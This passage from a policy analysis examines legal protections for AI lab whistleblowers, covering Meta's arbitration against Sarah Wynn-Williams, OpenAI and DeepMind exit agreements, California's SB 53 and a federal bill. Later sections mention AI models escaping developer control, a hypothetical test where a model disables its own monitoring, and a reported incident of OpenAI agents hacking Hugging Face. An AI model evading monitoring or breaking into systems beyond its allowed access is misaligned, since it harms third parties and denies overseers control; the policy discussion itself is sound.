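Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California on June 25, 2026. She asked the judge to lift the order, stop the arbitration and declare the main terms of the severance agreement unenforceable. Selendy Gay and Katz Banks Kumin represent her, according to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). In Britain, Ravi Naik of the law firm AWO spoke for her in Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*.

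There is no good evidence that Whistleblower Aid has represented her. Katz Banks Kumin has worked with the organisation on other cases, including Zatko's, which may cause confusion. Her lawsuit does not identify who helped with her 2024 report to the SEC, so Whistleblower Aid could have been involved then.

Meta argues that she took the money and broke her promise. It told the Associated Press that her book was "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims" (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year to enforce*). Stone had earlier called it "a mix of old claims and false accusations about our executives".

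Meta's argument about the contract is stronger than its argument about the book. She was an experienced executive, received a large payment and waited almost eight years to challenge the agreement, which makes it harder to argue that she signed under duress. Meta's claim that the book is false remains untested. In a July letter, published by his office in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley pointed out that Meta had no judgment that any of her statements was false. Because Meta chose to enforce the contract, it did not have to prove that the book was false. Meta also overstated the arbitrator's decision when it told the Associated Press that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. The arbitrator, Gowen, had found only that Meta was likely to win.

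Her own arguments have weak points too. Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, calls the order a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech that no one has yet ruled unlawful. American courts almost never allow one. But this order came from a private arbitrator enforcing a private contract, and courts let people give up speech rights knowingly and voluntarily. Her lawyers answer that an arbitrator cannot issue an order that a court could not. They cite *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the 1948 case in which the Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing private agreements that barred Black people from buying homes.

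She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration if they agreed to it before the dispute arose. She must show that this dispute began after she signed in 2017 but relates to harassment from before then. The argument is plausible because the dispute is about a book that describes the harassment, but Meta can reply that it is suing over a broken promise.

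Her other main argument is that Meta had publicly given up such terms. In 2018 Facebook said it would no longer force sexual harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 Meta told shareholders that it did not require "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. She says she relied on both statements when deciding to publish. Meta can answer that the first statement covered claims by employees and that the second did not mention severance agreements.

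The two sides argued before a federal judge in August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. On December 4, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described Wynn-Williams as under the order.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Facebook fired Wynn-Williams, she lost unvested stock, which she had not yet earned, as is normal in the industry. OpenAI put at risk equity that its employees had already earned. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

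The secrecy made these agreements worse for the public than an ordinary non-disparagement clause. When former employees say nothing bad about a company, people may conclude that they have no complaints. If nobody may mention the agreement, people can't take it into account when interpreting the silence.

OpenAI backed down within about a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the equity provision and had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature on them. The company told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

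This did not settle the separate question of reports to regulators. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards and to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements broke Rule 21F-17, which also applies to privately held companies, as OpenAI then was. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms did not address the complaint, because a former employee who is free to criticise OpenAI publicly may still believe that a confidentiality agreement forbids reporting to the SEC.

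The whistleblowers' lawyer was Stephen Kohn, who does not work for Whistleblower Aid. On August 1, Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its agreements. He later wrote to Meta that attempts to silence whistleblowers seemed common in "the tech industry more broadly" (Grassley, 2025).

### The request at Google DeepMind

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, were petitioning their managers to free them from a similar term. Their contracts forbid them to criticise the company even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which cites a *Washington Post* report. This is a non-disparagement clause, although the headline calls it an NDA.

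Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has begun to remove the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee argued that a clause the company cannot enforce must be there "to basically intimidate people."

The employee has a point. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose almost nothing by giving a written release. A statement to a newspaper is a poor substitute, because the company can change its mind and the researcher would then have to persuade a court or an arbitrator that the statement was binding, as Wynn-Williams now has to do.

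### Does confidentiality justify a ban on criticism?

A non-disclosure agreement already covers the secrets that AI labs have good reasons to keep, such as training methods a competitor could copy, security details a thief could use to steal a model, and private information about users and staff. A non-disparagement clause also bans criticism that reveals nothing confidential, such as "I left because I stopped trusting the company's leaders on safety."

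A better argument for non-disparagement clauses is that they help to end disputes. A company pays a departing employee, and each side promises not to attack the other in public. Without that promise, companies might offer less severance pay. This is a reasonable bargain when the quarrel is about a bonus or a bad manager. It is harder to defend when the criticism concerns a danger to other people, who get nothing from the deal and do not know about it. The argument also does not fit OpenAI's old agreements, in which the company threatened to take away what employees had already earned, or DeepMind's, which staff accepted as a condition of the job rather than to settle a dispute.

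A company could keep the clause for personal disputes and exempt concerns about risk, roughly as AI lab employees asked in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. But someone would have to decide which remarks are exempt. A researcher who says that a lab's chief executive ignored safety warnings is both raising a concern about risk and attacking a named person. If the contract has an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator would decide whether the remark was exempt after the researcher had spoken, and few people would want to take that chance at $50,000 a remark.

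## Protecting AI lab employees who warn of danger

Even an AI lab employee who never signed a non-disparagement clause can be fired for warning of danger. Many whistleblower laws forbid such firings only if the warning is about lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this gap, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

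They asked the companies to stop punishing criticism and to support open debate while protecting trade secrets, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed, a right that no American law gives AI employees.

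Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important existing statute for AI lab employees who warn of danger, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The section forbids employers from punishing workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company. LawAI imagines a lab whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the lab releases the model anyway and breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government.

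Some other states offer stronger protection. Illinois protects any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so a lab employee in Chicago may be better protected than one in San Francisco. Sayidali and colleagues count New York as an exception too.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap in California. It protects "covered employees", whom LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, they may report a violation of the act, or a danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists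 or outside safety groups.

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A tester's finding that a model was excellent at planning attacks with ordinary explosives could fall outside the definition.

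Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must update the whistleblower every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, argues that late amendments severely weakened the law. An analysis by the California Assembly confirms that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Excluding contractors is a serious loss because an outside tester may see the same dangerous result as an employee. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold from a risk to more than 100 people, in the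 version LawAI first analysed, to a risk to more than 50.

SB 53's remedies are also too weak to persuade many people to risk a lab salary. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two lawyers from Katz Banks Kumin, Whistleblower Aid's frequent co-counsel, pointed out that the law does not expressly let whistleblowers recover compensation for lost income or emotional distress.

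### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, with H.R. 3460 as its House companion) in May 2025. The bill covers AI-related violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger.

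The bill would protect former employees and contractors as well as current staff. They could report to Congress, most federal regulators and law enforcement agencies, or their own supervisors. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, where they could win back their job, double their lost wages and other damages. Employers could not use a contract or an arbitration clause to take these rights away. The bill offers no financial awards like those the SEC pays.

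The Senate sent the bill to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in October. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

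### Three cases

Suppose a lab tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and an employee knows that it skipped the tests. Haugen's lawyers used the same legal theory, that the company had misled investors, and it gives the employee the best protection of the three cases. Debevoise's March briefing listed SEC scrutiny of AI disclosures among the risks companies now face. It still matters whom the employee tells first, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC itself. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers internal reports, but mainly at publicly traded companies. At a private lab in California, an employee who had told only a manager would have to rely on section 1102.5. The federal bill would protect that internal report in every state, if the fraud was related to the lab's AI work.

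In the second case, a lab has published a safety framework that promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A model reaches that level, but the lab doesn't add the safeguards. Before 2026 this might have been only a broken promise. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the lab has broken state law. Covered employees can report this under SB 53, and colleagues it doesn't cover can use section 1102.5.

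The federal bill would give less protection to an employee who reports that a lab broke its own safety framework, because such a breach does not necessarily violate federal law. Where it doesn't, the employee would have to show a substantial and specific danger. Luskin wanted Congress to add breaches of internal safety rules to the bill, and cited OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024. California's approach is also limited, because the company writes the framework and a promise as vague as applying "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to break.

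In the third case, the one the "Right to Warn" signatories had in mind, a lab trains a model that some of its staff believe could escape human control. The lab has misled nobody, and its framework allows the training. Section 1102.5 does not protect staff who warn of the danger. SB 53 might, since its list of harms includes loss of control, but it covers only employees whose job involves managing such risks. They would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the catastrophic threshold. An engineer on the training team who saw the same evidence would probably have no protection.

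The federal bill would help that engineer only if the danger was "substantial and specific". Judges who apply the same words to federal employees look at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. A test in which the model disabled its own monitoring would probably be specific enough. Much of the worry about advanced AI is closer to a general belief that the company is moving too fast, which probably would not be. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that unusual risks, such as AI persuasion, might not clearly count as public health dangers either.

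### The trade secrets objection

According to The Information, several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against whistleblower protection bills, arguing that such laws put trade secrets at risk. However, Anthropic openly supported one such bill, SB 53.

The worry is reasonable if a law protects every kind of disclosure. LawAI points out that a company could then obtain a competitor's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it.

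Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who gives secrets to a competitor or a newspaper. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) argues that lawmakers can design protections that avoid trade secret violations. Confidential reports to regulators are the obvious way to do this, since the SEC and other agencies already handle companies' secrets. Government offices can leak or be hacked, which is a reason to create a secure reporting office rather than leave employees unprotected.

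The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers confidential disclosures only when they concern a suspected violation of law. The third case involves no suspected violation, so an employee who gave secret test results to the government could face a trade secrets claim as well as dismissal.

### What Whistleblower Aid offers AI employees

Whistleblower Aid's entry in the directory kept by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is the best evidence that the nonprofit wants AI cases. About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in technology. It offers AI employees its usual anonymous intake and free counsel, and is prepared to bring in outside AI experts from AIWI's "Third Opinion" service. AIWI built that service for employees who are unsure whether what they see is cause for concern and want to find out without revealing confidential information.

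According to the entry, Whistleblower Aid accepts cases with "no clear law-breaking" if the public interest is significant, but excludes cases with "no suspected law-breaking". An employee can come with a suspicion and let the lawyers look for a violation. In the third case, they might find that the lab had misled investors or ignored part of its framework. If they found nothing and the employee simply wanted to warn the public, the case would be out of scope, so the office could turn away the kind of person who wrote the 2024 letter.

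This follows from Tye's idea of lawful disclosure. Without a suspected violation, there may be no agency with a duty to act and no law against retaliation. A lawyer can then offer little except advice to be careful, though that advice could be valuable to someone about to risk their career.

Whistleblower Aid is also limited by where its lawyers can practice. The directory lists them as licensed in Washington, D.C., Maryland, New York and Connecticut, but not in California, where most of the leading labs are based. For claims under California law, the group would probably need a local partner, and it has often worked with other firms.

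Whistleblower Aid's public work on AI labs is much more limited than the directory entry suggests. There is no record that it has advertised to lab employees, as it did to federal staff in 2017, or taken a position on SB 53 or the federal bill. Its press releases between June 2024 and early 2025 do not mention AI labs. The closest is a June 18, 2024 release about a client's allegation that Airbnb had quietly dismantled its team investigating members of dangerous organisations on the platform.

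Whistleblower Aid is not listed as a supporter of three 2025 efforts on AI whistleblowing, though the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project joined all three. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, June 2, 2025) lists six organisations that endorsed the federal bill. Later that month, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In July, AIWI launched a joint call for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Signing a letter takes little effort, so Whistleblower Aid's absence suggests that AI law has not been a priority for it, though not that it opposes these protections.

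### Psst and The Signals Network

Employees who do not fit Whistleblower Aid's rules have other options. Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, lets tech workers deposit an encrypted account of their concerns. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that Psst's staff connect people who have similar complaints and that volunteer lawyers advise them throughout. This approach is well suited to employees of AI labs, because companies increasingly divide information among teams and one employee may see only part of a problem. The Signals Network provides legal support, housing and mental health care. Housing could matter a great deal to someone who has just lost their salary, and Whistleblower Aid no longer offers financial support.

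AIWI also directs AI employees who need help with legal bills to LASST's defence fund, which gives AI safety whistleblowers grants and free legal advice.

### The labs' own reporting channels

Most employees raise problems within their own company first. SEC figures from 2021 show that about three-quarters of award recipients had reported the problem internally before going to the agency. Of the six AI companies AIWI rated for its campaign *AI Companies*, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and none had published results, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them. One lab employee told AIWI's researchers that people who raise concerns should expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

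OpenAI released its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer criticised it for sending complaints through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Anthropic later released a policy too, and OpenAI has since updated its own. One company, which AIWI has not named, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

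Employees can compare companies' published policies and cite them in a dispute. But outsiders cannot tell whether a policy works unless the company also publishes the results.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation.

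Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

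*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Koch, who founded AIWI, wrote it with two other critics of OpenAI. Korbak had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. If that is accurate, it undermines OpenAI's claim that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety.

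On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the three "apparent whistleblowers" OpenAI had fired. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are an ordinary privacy setting, but they make it hard for either side to prove what the researchers shared.

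*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that people outside the labs currently hear about safety incidents only when the companies choose to disclose them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but the state does not have to publish those reports.

Whistleblower Aid is not known to represent any of the three researchers, and the new laws might not help them much. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a conversation with a group like Redwood, even if the employee reveals nothing secret. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns with their managers.

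According to the House letter, two other OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The two employees went to people who could fix the problem, as both laws intend. But to qualify for SB 53's protection for reports of danger, they would have needed reasonable cause to fear more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at another company's servers might cause neither.
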